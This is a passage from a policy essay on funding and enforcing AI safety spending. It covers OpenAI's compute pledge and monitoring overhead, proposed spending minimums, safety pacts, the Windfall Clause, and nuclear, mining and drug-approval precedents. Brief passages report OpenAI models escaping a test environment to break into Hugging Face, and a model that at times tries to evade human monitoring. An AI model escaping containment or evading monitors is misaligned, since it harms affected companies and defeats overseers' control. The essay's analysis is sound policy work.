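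A schedule still needs someone to enforce it. Senior executives of OpenAI, the company that had made the pledge, turned down the team's requests. The senators could ask questions, but their letter had no legal force. As with Buffett's promise to the Gates Foundation, it is hard to identify anyone who could have sued. Researchers who joined the team because of the promised compute had at least relied on the pledge, but they had strong reasons to keep quiet. Departing employees had to sign agreements that let OpenAI take back their vested shares if they criticized the company. Altman said he had not known about that provision, that OpenAI had never used it, and that the company was correcting its exit paperwork. Even so, Kahn's sources would talk only anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both.

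The 20 percent figure was somewhat useful because journalists and senators could ask whether OpenAI was honoring it, which they could not have done with a promise to take safety seriously. Their questions embarrassed OpenAI somewhat. But Kahn published his account after the team was gone, and neither his article nor the senators' letter brought the team back.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, calls for companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become widely mandated standards. He suggests that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. The standards would govern whether a model's development can continue, not how much a company must spend on safety, but his reasons for wanting outside enforcement apply to spending as well.

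### What OpenAI discloses now

OpenAI recently published another 20 percent figure, which is easy to confuse with the pledge. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a much larger monitoring system. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors, which is the compute used to run models rather than train them. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will not bill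 customers for the extra compute.

Monitoring is real safety spending, but the 20 percent applies only to the work being monitored. Monitoring's share of OpenAI's total compute must therefore be smaller, and OpenAI has not published it. If a tenth of a 1.9-gigawatt fleet ran monitored inference, monitoring would take 0.038 gigawatts, almost exactly a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 capacity. On the company's broad interpretation of the pledge, monitoring alone could come close to fulfilling it without any new research on aligning superintelligence.

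OpenAI could evidently report more. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) describes in detail how the company's researchers work. For example, the median researcher's daily use of AI agents would cost more than $600 at customer prices. OpenAI also found that most of the processor time for experiments with its Astra models between July 20 and August 6 went to runs intended to test safety and security improvements, but it gives no such share for its research as a whole. Pachocki writes that OpenAI invests heavily in alignment, but he also gives no figure.

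Restricting work on a dangerous model may be worthwhile, but it shouldn't be counted as safety spending, because it doesn't turn that model's compute into safety research. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. The same data shows that the number of processors assigned to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2 percent over the next week, but researchers moved other models onto them, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI did say that it was giving safety and alignment work priority in the move to its new secure environments.

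Outsiders are also beginning to see more of OpenAI's safety work. In November 2026, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Such access would have been valuable in 2023, but a team can find faults in a model without learning how much compute the company uses to prevent them.

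Anthropic's public pledges don't include a comparable number, because its new 5 percent fund excludes safety research, which stays in the ordinary budget. Percentages alone wouldn't allow a fair comparison between companies either. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could each report 20 percent while one counted only alignment research, another added monitoring and the third included the training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions.

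### A billion dollars' worth of its own tools

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI promised $1 billion to help organizations that provide essential services defend themselves against AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The commitment consists of subsidized access to OpenAI's own cybersecurity tools, with training and technical support. The first recipients are to be American water utilities, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits. The commitment comes from the company and is separate from the OpenAI Foundation's grants.

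Pachocki thinks there is only a short time to use the best available models to secure critical systems, and a small water utility probably can't pay for them. If the tools prevent an attack, the people who depend on the utility benefit as much as they would from a cash grant.

But the $1 billion may greatly overstate what OpenAI is giving up. Suppose a utility pays $20,000 for access with a list price of $100,000. OpenAI can call the $80,000 difference a contribution. But if the service costs $30,000 to provide, OpenAI loses only $10,000 and gains a customer who may later pay full price. If OpenAI is short of compute and could have sold the same capacity to someone else, the true cost is higher and could approach the full $80,000.

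The subsidy also pays for defenses against AI attacks in general and does little to make OpenAI's own models safer. OpenAI released Astra on the same day and said the model could at times try to evade human monitoring, a problem that a discount for a water utility does not address.

Excluding such help altogether would be too strict, since protecting people from AI-enabled attacks fits any sensible definition of safety spending. A fair count would take what the help costs OpenAI, including any sales it gives up, subtract what recipients pay, and list the result separately from research on the company's own models. Counting the help at list price would let a developer increase its reported safety spending by raising its prices.

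## Two proposals: a third of research budgets now, or a share of profits later

In October 2023, three months after OpenAI announced its compute pledge, a group of prominent researchers asked AI developers to spend a share of their whole research budget on safety instead of a fixed amount. Another group had already proposed that AI companies commit to giving away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous. The research commitment would cost developers money while they are still competing with each other, whereas the profit commitment would cost them almost nothing until they had made those enormous profits.

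### One third for safety

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to devote "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" to safety and ethical use. The paper came out a week before the first international summit on AI safety, and *Science* published a revised version in May 2024. Its 25 signatories include the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

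They wanted safety funding to be "comparable" to funding for capabilities, and didn't derive the one-third figure from a model of risk. A company that gave one third to safety could still spend twice as much on capabilities. Their main evidence of neglect was an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety. They also argued that training bigger models won't solve problems such as detecting false but convincing answers, so these problems need their own research, and perhaps breakthroughs. They judged that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early.

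Publications are a poor measure of budgets, but a rough figure is now available for one developer. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety. The estimate covers one week and relies on approximate labels. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If 60 percent of that went to research, as one estimate for 2025 suggests, a third of research compute would have cost about $1.1 billion for the quarter, and 6 percent about $200 million. The true gap may be smaller, because the third that researchers proposed also covers work on bias and on defenses against misuse, which Anthropic may not have labeled as safety.

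When the paper came out, Insurance Journal reported that some companies had complained of high compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Russell called the claim that regulation stifles innovation "ridiculous". These comments were about the paper's wider proposals for regulation and don't settle whether a third is the right amount.

There are two better objections to the figure itself. A developer that raised safety spending from 6 to 33 percent of its research budget in a year would probably exceed what it could absorb and waste some of the money. It might also lose ground to a rival that ignored the call. Bengio and colleagues recognized the second problem, writing that without breakthroughs in safety, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who take more risks. But they addressed the one-third call to those developers without a schedule or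 anyone to enforce it. Their proposals for regulation include audits, liability and licensing, but no legal minimum for safety spending.

### From a request to a legal minimum

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed such a minimum. The group, which forecasts AI progress, wants the US government to require frontier developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Safety would get at least five times as much compute as capabilities research, whereas the call for a third of research budgets would allow safety to get half as much as capabilities. The safety minimum would start at about 5 percent, so little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and rise once the system seemed to work.

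The AI Futures Project doubts that regulators could tell safety research from capabilities research, because much research mixes the two and companies know far more about it than regulators do. It would instead make companies publish the results and most of the code from their safety compute. A company that disguised capabilities research as safety work would pay for the experiments and share what it learned with its competitors. Companies could also meet the safety compute requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

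Having to publish may lead researchers to avoid experiments on the company's newest models if the details would leak. The AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions and let researchers appeal to auditors for more. Even so, it would rather have the government limit the risk each company may take than fix shares of compute. A fixed share slows development most while models are relatively weak, when the extra time is less valuable.

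Gan's model supports spending early. A developer divides its compute among customers, capabilities research and safety research, and the monthly risk of catastrophe is

(*h* + *k* × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the risk of operating models at their current level, *k* is the risk added by each step forward, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to *S* halves the risk in every later month, so knowledge gained early protects more of the future than the same knowledge gained late.

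Gan compared plans that reduce service to customers by the same amount. In the baseline, 5 percent of compute goes to safety and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. A constant safety share of 14.8 percent lowers that chance to 57.7 percent. A share of 25.8 percent until AI systems are three tenths of the way to the most advanced level in Gan's model, and 5 percent after that, lowers it to 52.1 percent. The 75 percent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date, which favors early spending. The comparison is more informative about timing than about the actual risk.

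### Laws that require a process but no amount

None of the main AI laws requires a developer to spend a given sum, or a given share of anything, on safety:

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of the largest developers | Minimum safety spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | None |
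| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models apply since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Test models, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect models from theft | None |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary agreement of September 2026 | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, with outside audits and a board committee | None |

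Congress has not set a minimum either. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to submit advanced systems to a federal testing program, which is again a duty to follow a process. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a week in June 2026 when a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act and OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework both appeared.

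A duty to follow a process costs money because testing takes staff and compute, but the developer largely decides how much to spend and can spend less if it finds a cheaper way to comply. A duty to spend fixes the amount but doesn't guarantee good work. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to combining the two duties. Its signatories agree to give the people who manage serious risks "appropriate" staff, money and compute, but the code doesn't specify an amount.

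California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a developer that voluntarily wrote a minimum safety share into its framework and then missed it could face a penalty. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every 24 minutes in the second quarter of 2026. A developer could also lower its minimum by publishing a revised framework with its reasons for the change.

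A levy would take the decision away from the developer. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ended a 2025 paper on AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, should fund safety research. At Anthropic's mid-2026 rate of spending, a 1 percent levy on its compute and infrastructure would raise about $220 million a year. Payments would start as soon as a developer bought or rented chips, long before it made a profit. Amodei suggested in 2025 that governments might take perhaps 3 percent of AI companies' revenue, but he wanted to redistribute that money to the public as AI changed the economy.

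A levy also lets someone other than the developer choose the research. But outside researchers can't study unreleased models unless the developer gives them access, so a levy works best with a right of access. The government might also collect the money and spend it slowly or on something else.

The think tank IFP proposed a more conditional approach in 2026. If automated AI research passed a defined danger threshold, policy would encourage companies to move resources out of the riskiest activities. They could put those resources into making further automation safer, or into serving customers and building applications. A company could therefore cooperate fully without spending more on safety, and it would have no new obligation before the threshold was passed.

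### When rivals bind themselves

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) used game theory in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* to ask whether competing developers could make binding safety agreements with each other. Such agreements might keep a careful developer from falling behind.

In their model, two developers race through about 100 rounds for a prize that they set at 10,000 in their main examples. Each developer either works safely throughout or cuts corners throughout. Safe work costs slightly more, and cutting corners makes a developer 50 percent faster. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers that finish together split it. But a winner that cut corners may suffer a disaster and lose everything. If the chance of disaster is 60 percent, a developer's average prize per round is as follows, leaving out small costs and income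 along the way:

| | Rival works safely | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | 50 | 0 |
| Developer cuts corners | 60 | 30 |

The developer earns more by cutting corners whatever its rival does. But if both cut corners, each gets 30, compared with 50 if both work safely. With this speed advantage, individual and joint interests conflict in this way when the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent. Above that range, developers tend to work safely out of self-interest. Below it, the two earn more in total by cutting corners.

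Han and colleagues then let the developers make a pact before the race. It takes effect only if both agree. If one breaks it, either the other developer or an outside institution can slow the cheater down, though a developer that does this also slows itself somewhat. A developer may sign and comply, sign and cheat, refuse to sign and openly neglect safety, or work safely without signing. In the simulations, developers tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

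When the risk is low, developers that openly refuse the pact come to dominate. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful strategy is to sign, work safely and punish cheating, but to cut corners against anyone who won't sign. A rival therefore can't stay out of the pact and still benefit from the other developer's caution. At higher risks, developers work safely even without a pact.

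The alternative to voluntary pacts is to punish everyone who cuts corners. If punishment is strong and puts little burden on the punisher, it suppresses risk-taking even when the risk is low and speed is beneficial in the model. If punishing burdens the punisher, a lot of unsafe work survives at middle levels of risk. Voluntary pacts do better in both cases, although some developers sign and then cheat when punishment is inefficient.

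The case against blanket sanctions assumes that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. At a 20 percent risk, two developers that cut corners earn 120 per round between them, while a safe pair earns 100. If each disaster also did 10,000 worth of harm to other people, the expected harm would be 30 per round, and safe work would be better overall. OpenAI and Anthropic warn that advanced AI could harm everyone. For risks like that, a rule that covers every developer looks much better than it does in the paper.

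A pact on safety spending would also need auditors. In the model, developers can tell when a partner has cheated, but real developers can't see how their rivals divide their compute. OpenAI's own safety researchers couldn't find out how the company was calculating their 20 percent.

### The Windfall Clause

Han and colleagues contrast their pact with a proposal to share the prize after the race. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, which they presented at a conference in 2020, suggested that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of any extremely large future profits. The required share would rise with profits as a percentage of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. The right-hand column here assumes world output of about $120 trillion:

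| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share owed on profit within the band | Band in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 percent | 0 | Up to $120 billion |
| 0.1 to 1 percent | 1 percent | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion |
| 1 to 10 percent | 20 percent | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Over 10 percent | 50 percent | Over $12 trillion |

In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent on the next $2.41 trillion and 20 percent on the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is $488 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit. If world output were $120 trillion, a company making a profit of $1 trillion a year would owe only $8.8 billion.

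The legal argument relies on the profits being unlikely when a company signs. American courts usually defer to directors who give away company money if the gift could plausibly benefit the company, and they judge the decision by what the directors knew at the time. Assuming that a company in 2019 had a 1 percent chance of earning those profits, O'Keefe and colleagues put the present cost of the promise at about $649 million, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They compared the clause to the share options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually paid him more than $5.3 billion before tax but were reasonable pay when Facebook was a small company with an uncertain future.

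The same reasoning makes the clause harder to adopt as success becomes more likely. At a 30 percent chance of the same profits, the promise would cost thirty times as much, nearly $20 billion, and directors would have more trouble defending it to shareholders. So a company has to sign long before it pays, and it may regret the promise in the meantime. OpenAI's cap on investors' returns was also a promise about distant profits, and the company dropped it when it needed more capital.

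O'Keefe and colleagues answered two common criticisms. The first is that governments could simply tax the profits. They replied that persuading a few companies is easier than winning a political majority, and that a contract can send money abroad while most taxes stay in one country. The clause could also excuse a company whose taxes were already high. *Democratising AI* (2023) also presents the clause as a middle way, given concerns that taxes may not capture enough of a monopoly's profits. The second criticism is that companies would find loopholes, and here O'Keefe and colleagues' answer is weaker. They hope that careful drafting and monitoring would catch most evasion, but accept that the clause probably can't stop a company that deliberately breaks its word. Companies can also reduce their profits legally, for example by spending all their revenue on chips, which would leave nothing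 to share.

Even a perfectly enforced Windfall Clause couldn't pay for safety work before the danger arises. O'Keefe and colleagues define a windfall as profit that a company could not earn without a breakthrough that transforms the economy, so the money would arrive only after the company had built the system and sold its services on a vast scale. The clause takes little before then because they also wanted signatories to stay competitive with companies that don't sign. Nuclear operators, by contrast, have to set money aside while a plant is running to cover the cost of closing it.

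The clause mainly addresses lost jobs, inequality and political instability, so this is not really a failure. The only mistake would be to count such a promise as safety spending.

### Giving that waits for the stock market

Anthropic's new fund also grows with the company's success but, unlike the Windfall Clause, starts with a large stake. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), as of October Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund or receive its money.

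The personal pledges are larger. Anthropic listed on November 19, 2026 at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion and the 80 percent its co-founders had promised at $112 billion. The fund, staff pledges and company matches could provide another $156 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). But when the company's value fell to about $1 trillion later that month, the value of the founders' pledge fell to about $75 billion.

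Little of this money is available yet. ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The donors also haven't reserved the money for safety, and charities working on global health and animal welfare hope to receive some of it. The historian Benjamin Soskis expects this generation of donors to feel more urgency than earlier ones, but says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

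In September 2026 Alexander Berger, who runs the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, said that AI wealth might add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public and donors spent 10 percent of their assets a year (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Anthropic has since gone public.

Berger's estimates came from Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. Her post *The third wave of American philanthropy* put the new charitable assets at $370 billion, including about $90 billion from Anthropic's founders and $60 billion from its employees. Most of the remaining $220 billion is presumably the OpenAI Foundation's stake. Ransohoff considered a 10 percent payout conservative because foundations pay out 5 to 9 percent and donor-advised funds 20 to 25 percent.

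That looks optimistic for the OpenAI Foundation, which would have to spend $22 billion a year. If it kept to its apparent 2026 pace of about $1.5 billion a year while the others paid out 10 percent, the yearly total would be about $16.5 billion. These figures cover all charitable causes, and nobody has estimated how much would go to AI safety.

Some of the safety money would pay for independent checks on the same companies whose shares produced it. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, one of two organizations that OpenAI asked to analyze the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If an evaluator finds a fault that forces a developer to withdraw its best model, the developer's share price may fall, leaving the evaluator's donors with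 less to give. The developer may also be cutting its own safety staff at the same time to save money.

Donors could weaken this link by selling their shares early and promising several years of grants in cash. The link isn't inevitable, since most of Coefficient Giving's existing money came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Redwood received its $36 million grant in November 2025, eight months before the break-in. If the grant had depended on Anthropic's listing, it would have arrived at least four months after the break-in.

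## Industries that must pay for safety first: nuclear plants, mines and medicines

Many companies would rather put off expensive duties until they have made their money. Someone has to dismantle a nuclear plant when it stops earning money, restore the land around an exhausted coal mine, and find out whether a drug already on sale helps the people who take it. By then the company may be bankrupt or have little reason to hurry. US regulators therefore make nuclear operators save for the dismantling and coal operators post a guarantee for the restoration, and they can now refuse to approve some drugs until the research has started.

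### Nuclear plants

When a US nuclear plant closes, its owner must remove enough radioactive material for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to end the plant's license. This work, called decommissioning, can cost more than $1 billion per reactor and brings in no revenue. In 1988 the NRC set rules to ensure that owners would have the money. According to the NRC's inspector general, an owner must set up a trust fund or get a guarantee from its parent company before the plant starts operating. A trust keeps the money outside the owner's control and restricts its use to decommissioning.

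The NRC's formula for the minimum starts at $105 million, in 1986 dollars, for a large pressurized-water reactor, the most common American type. Each year the owner adjusts that figure with an index weighted 65 percent to labor costs, 13 percent to energy and 22 percent to burying radioactive waste. By the end of 2024, the minimum for Byron 1 in Illinois had reached $559 million. An owner can instead use an estimate for its own site, as long as it isn't below the formula's minimum.

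Owners report to the NRC every two years, or every year once a plant is within five years of closing. They state how much they have, how much they need, what they still plan to contribute and what returns they expect. An owner with a shortfall must correct it before the next report is due, through new contributions, investment growth or a guarantee from its parent company. The NRC can also change an owner's contribution schedule. The NRC's *Summary of Staff Biennial Review and Findings* (2026) found no shortfalls at any of the 94 operating reactors, whose trusts held about $84 billion at the end of 2024.

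NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* gives the figures for each reactor. At 70 of the 94, the trust already held at least the required amount. These four show how much the funds vary, in 2024 dollars:

| Reactor | In the trust | Projected balance at closing | Required amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Verde 3, Arizona | $1,646 million | $2,602 million | $570 million |
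| Vogtle 3, Georgia | $39 million | $996 million | $549 million |
| Perry, Ohio | $636 million | $652 million | $697 million |
| Beaver Valley 1, Pennsylvania | $360 million | $415 million | $921 million (site estimate) |

Vogtle 3 has nearly four decades left to run. At 2 percent a year after inflation, its $39 million would grow to only about $81 million in that time, so almost all the projected balance depends on future contributions and their earnings. An early closure would leave a large gap. The NRC decides case by case how long an owner has to fill such a gap, taking the owner's finances into account.

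Perry and Beaver Valley 1 are the only operating reactors with a projected balance below the requirement. The NRC passed both because it also considers what a trust will earn during decommissioning, which may take up to 60 years. At 2 percent a year, Beaver Valley's $415 million would take about 40 years to reach $921 million. The NRC therefore lets the owner defer some of the work while the fund grows. Deferral does less harm here than in most cases because a closed reactor becomes less radioactive over time.

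The required minimum may also be too low. The NRC says it does not represent the actual cost of decommissioning but assures that owners have "the bulk of the funds". *Nuclear Decommissioning Trusts*, a study by the investment consultancy Callan, found that site-specific estimates in 2024 totaled over $65 billion, compared with $33 billion under the formula. Some of the difference may come from costs the NRC excludes, since its definition of decommissioning covers only radioactive contamination. The trusts of investor-owned utilities held 103.7 percent of estimated costs and those of public utilities 76.4 percent. Both were records, but utilities contributed only $163 million that year, less than 0.2 percent of what the trusts held. The trusts have relied mostly on investment returns, so a long slump in the markets would require much larger contributions.

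Owners have rarely been caught misusing decommissioning trust funds. Nuclear News' *NRC could improve decommissioning trust fund oversight, OIG reports* (2025) describes four violations in 2023 and 2024, in which owners spent $266,000 from the trusts on unrelated activities. Owners don't always bear the cost of a shortfall. ExchangeMonitor's *Morning Briefing* (2018) reported a $35 million gap at Peach Bottom 1, a Pennsylvania reactor that closed decades ago, and said the company covered it with additional financial assurance. More recently, according to the NRC, that assurance has consisted of charges that utility customers can't avoid and that rise to cover any shortfall.

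### Coal mines

A US coal operator must post a bond before it starts digging. If the operator fails to restore the land, the regulator can use the bond to pay someone else to do it. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), by Congress's audit office, put these guarantees at about $10.2 billion in 2017. They take three forms:

- With a surety bond, another company promises to pay if the operator doesn't.
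- With a collateral bond, the operator pledges an asset such as a certificate of deposit.
- With a self-bond, the operator promises to pay out of its own funds.

A company that sells surety bonds loses money if a mine operator defaults, so it has good reason to check the operator's finances and charge more for a risky mine. A self-bond has no such outside check, but federal law lets regulators accept one from an operator that looks financially strong. The operator then avoids paying for a surety bond and keeps its assets free for other uses. The Nation's *Big Coal Is Bankrupt. Who Will Pay to Clean Up Its Mess?* describes self-bonding in Wyoming, where companies told regulators they had enough money to restore their mines, and regulators accepted the risk that they were wrong.

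Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, three of the four largest US coal companies, went bankrupt between August 2015 and April 2016. Alpha and Arch together had about $900 million of clean-up work to do in Wyoming. Peabody had $1.4 billion to do in all, about $800 million of it in Wyoming. Earth Track's *Self-Bonding in an Era of Coal Bankruptcy* counted $3.86 billion of self-bonds nationwide, of which companies in bankruptcy held $2.4 billion, or 62 percent.

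Self-bonds fail when regulators most need them. While coal prices are high, an operator can easily afford to restore its land, so the regulator doesn't need a guarantee. When prices collapse, the operator may be unable to pay, and its self-bond is then worth little. A collapse also affects many operators at once. Peabody's shares fell from a record $1,300 in 2008 to just over $2 shortly before it went bankrupt, so regulators who checked its finances in a good year would have learned little about the risk.

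Bankruptcy did not automatically leave taxpayers to pay for restoring the land. Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, noted that each of the three companies had emerged from bankruptcy or soon would, and that the law still obliged them to restore their land. It was unclear whether they could afford to replace their self-bonds with something safer. In May 2016 the director of the federal mining regulator recommended that states temporarily stop accepting new self-bonds (Insurance Journal, *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines’ Self-Bonding*, 2016).

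According to Courthouse News, the Bureau of Land Management had stopped accepting self-bonds for hard-rock mines in 2001 after similar bankruptcies. By 2018 coal mining was the only extractive or renewable energy industry in which companies could still guarantee themselves, and GAO advised Congress to end the practice.

A good bond secures the money for reclamation but doesn't set a date for the work, so the operator still has some control over when the money is spent. Democrats on the House Natural Resources Committee, who counted at least 68 coal company bankruptcies since 2012, asked GAO to examine whether operators were avoiding reclamation by leaving mines idle for long periods. An operator that calls its mine idle can say it might resume digging, much as a foundation can say it is waiting for a better opportunity.

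### Medicines on sale before the evidence is complete

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually wants evidence that a drug helps patients live longer or feel better before a company can sell it. Since 1992 it has offered a faster route, accelerated approval, for drugs that treat serious diseases. A company can start selling such a drug based on a surrogate endpoint, which is an early sign (such as a shrinking tumor) that the FDA thinks is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients do benefit.

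The faster route has brought important drugs to patients about three years earlier. But once a company is selling its drug, it has less reason to finish the research. A confirmatory trial costs money, and a bad result could end sales. The trial also becomes harder to run, because patients who can get the drug from a doctor may not want to join a study where they might get a placebo.

Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023), in *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval*, examined the trials that the FDA required for drugs given accelerated approval between January 2012 and July 2021. Companies had a median of 3.5 years to finish a trial. Of the 100 trials completed or due by September 2021, 54 were late, including 15 of the 16 for diseases other than cancer. Half of the late trials eventually met the requirement, a median of one year after the deadline. Another 24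 were still incomplete, a median of 1.8 years overdue.

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, by the federal health department's inspector general, gives a lower figure because it leaves out trials that finished late. Of 278 approvals from 1992 to 2021, 104 had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had missed their original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the drugs with overdue trials.

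Other counts look better. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* examined 30 approvals that had gone unconfirmed for more than 3.2 years and classed 22 as on time, but 12 of those were on time only because their milestones had been revised. RAPS's *Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reports on a study in which companies had completed 76 of 88 required or promised trials by the end of 2023. That study covers all kinds of research on drugs already on the market, including safety trials, and completing a trial is easier than completing it on time.

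Drugs with smaller benefits seem to take longer to win regular approval. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, studied 102 uses of cancer drugs that later won regular approval. The median time to regular approval was 2.3 years when the confirmatory trial found a large benefit and 3.9 years for the rest. Companies may be slower to test a drug they doubt, but a small benefit also takes longer to detect. Tibau and colleagues advise doctors and patients to treat a delay as a warning, whatever the cause.

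### The power to refuse approval

The FDA could already withdraw a drug if the company didn't pursue its confirmatory trial diligently, as FDA Law Blog's *When is a confirmatory trial underway or conducted with due diligence* (2025) explains. But withdrawal takes the drug away from patients who may believe it is keeping them alive. In December 2022 Congress let the agency require that the trial be "underway prior to approval", before any patient depends on the drug. The law also lets the FDA set enrollment targets and completion dates, requires companies to report progress about every six months, and provides a faster procedure for withdrawing drugs.

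FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), a draft that doesn't bind the agency, defines a trial as underway if it has a reasonable completion date, the company's progress and plans make timely completion likely, and the company has started enrolling patients. The FDA intends to withhold approval until a required trial meets this standard. It may insist that the company finish enrolling before approval if enrollment would be especially hard once the drug is on sale. It may make exceptions for some very rare diseases, or for a trial that can't begin until an outbreak occurs.

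The FDA first used the new power in March 2024, according to BioCentury's *First complete response letter for lack of confirmatory trial enrollment*. It declined to approve Regeneron's drug odronextamab for two kinds of lymphoma. Regeneron (2024) said that enrollment in the confirmatory trials was the only obstacle and that the FDA had found no problem with the drug's safety or effectiveness. Eleven months later, Regeneron announced in *Odronextamab BLA Accepted for FDA Review* (2025) that it had reached the FDA's enrollment target for one of the two lymphomas and that the agency had accepted a new application.

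The refusal gave Regeneron a strong reason to enroll patients quickly, because it couldn't sell the drug in the United States until it did. But American patients had to wait for a drug that was already available in the European Union, and 80 percent of patients with that lymphoma had responded to it in an earlier trial. Richard Pazdur, then head of the FDA's cancer center, accepted such delays in principle. Citeline's *Accelerated Approval* reports him saying that he would not grant accelerated approval without a trial under way, even for a product shown to be safe and effective.

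Older approvals suggest that starting confirmatory trials early saves time. In Tibau and colleagues' data, cancer drugs whose confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval won regular approval after a median of 2.8 years, compared with 5.6 years for the others. The difference matters more for drugs that don't work. CenterWatch's *New Trial Designs Needed to Make Accelerated Approval Work, FDA Leaders Say* gives a median of 3.8 years until withdrawal if the trial was running at approval and 7.3 years if it wasn't. These comparisons can't prove that an early start caused the whole difference, since companies with better drugs or more money may also start sooner.

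It is too early to know how much the 2022 law has reduced delays. At the old median allowance of 3.5 years, a trial for a drug approved in early 2023 would have come due only in mid-2026. Some drugs also reach the market with unfinished research outside the accelerated pathway. *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026) describes Tavneos, which treats a group of rare autoimmune diseases. The FDA approved it in 2021 over the objections of some of its own experts, who were concerned partly about limited safety data, and required the manufacturer to study its safety afterwards. By the fall of 2025, the study had enrolled 21 of its planned 300 patients. Liver damage was one of the side effects it was supposed to investigate, and the FDA has meanwhile identified dozens of cases that the drug possibly or probably caused.

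A condition also depends on a regulator willing to enforce it and ask for the right research. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* reviewed 24 drugs and found three that the FDA had approved despite concerns from its own reviewers or advisory committees. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* found that for 23 of 38 drugs, every confirmatory trial used surrogate endpoints again. A company could finish such a trial on time without finding out whether patients live longer.

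### Paying for a clean-up and preventing a harm

Nuclear trusts and mining bonds work because the clean-up can wait. Engineers can estimate its cost, and a dollar in a trust will still be useful when the plant closes. If the owner has gone bankrupt by then, someone else can do the work with that money.

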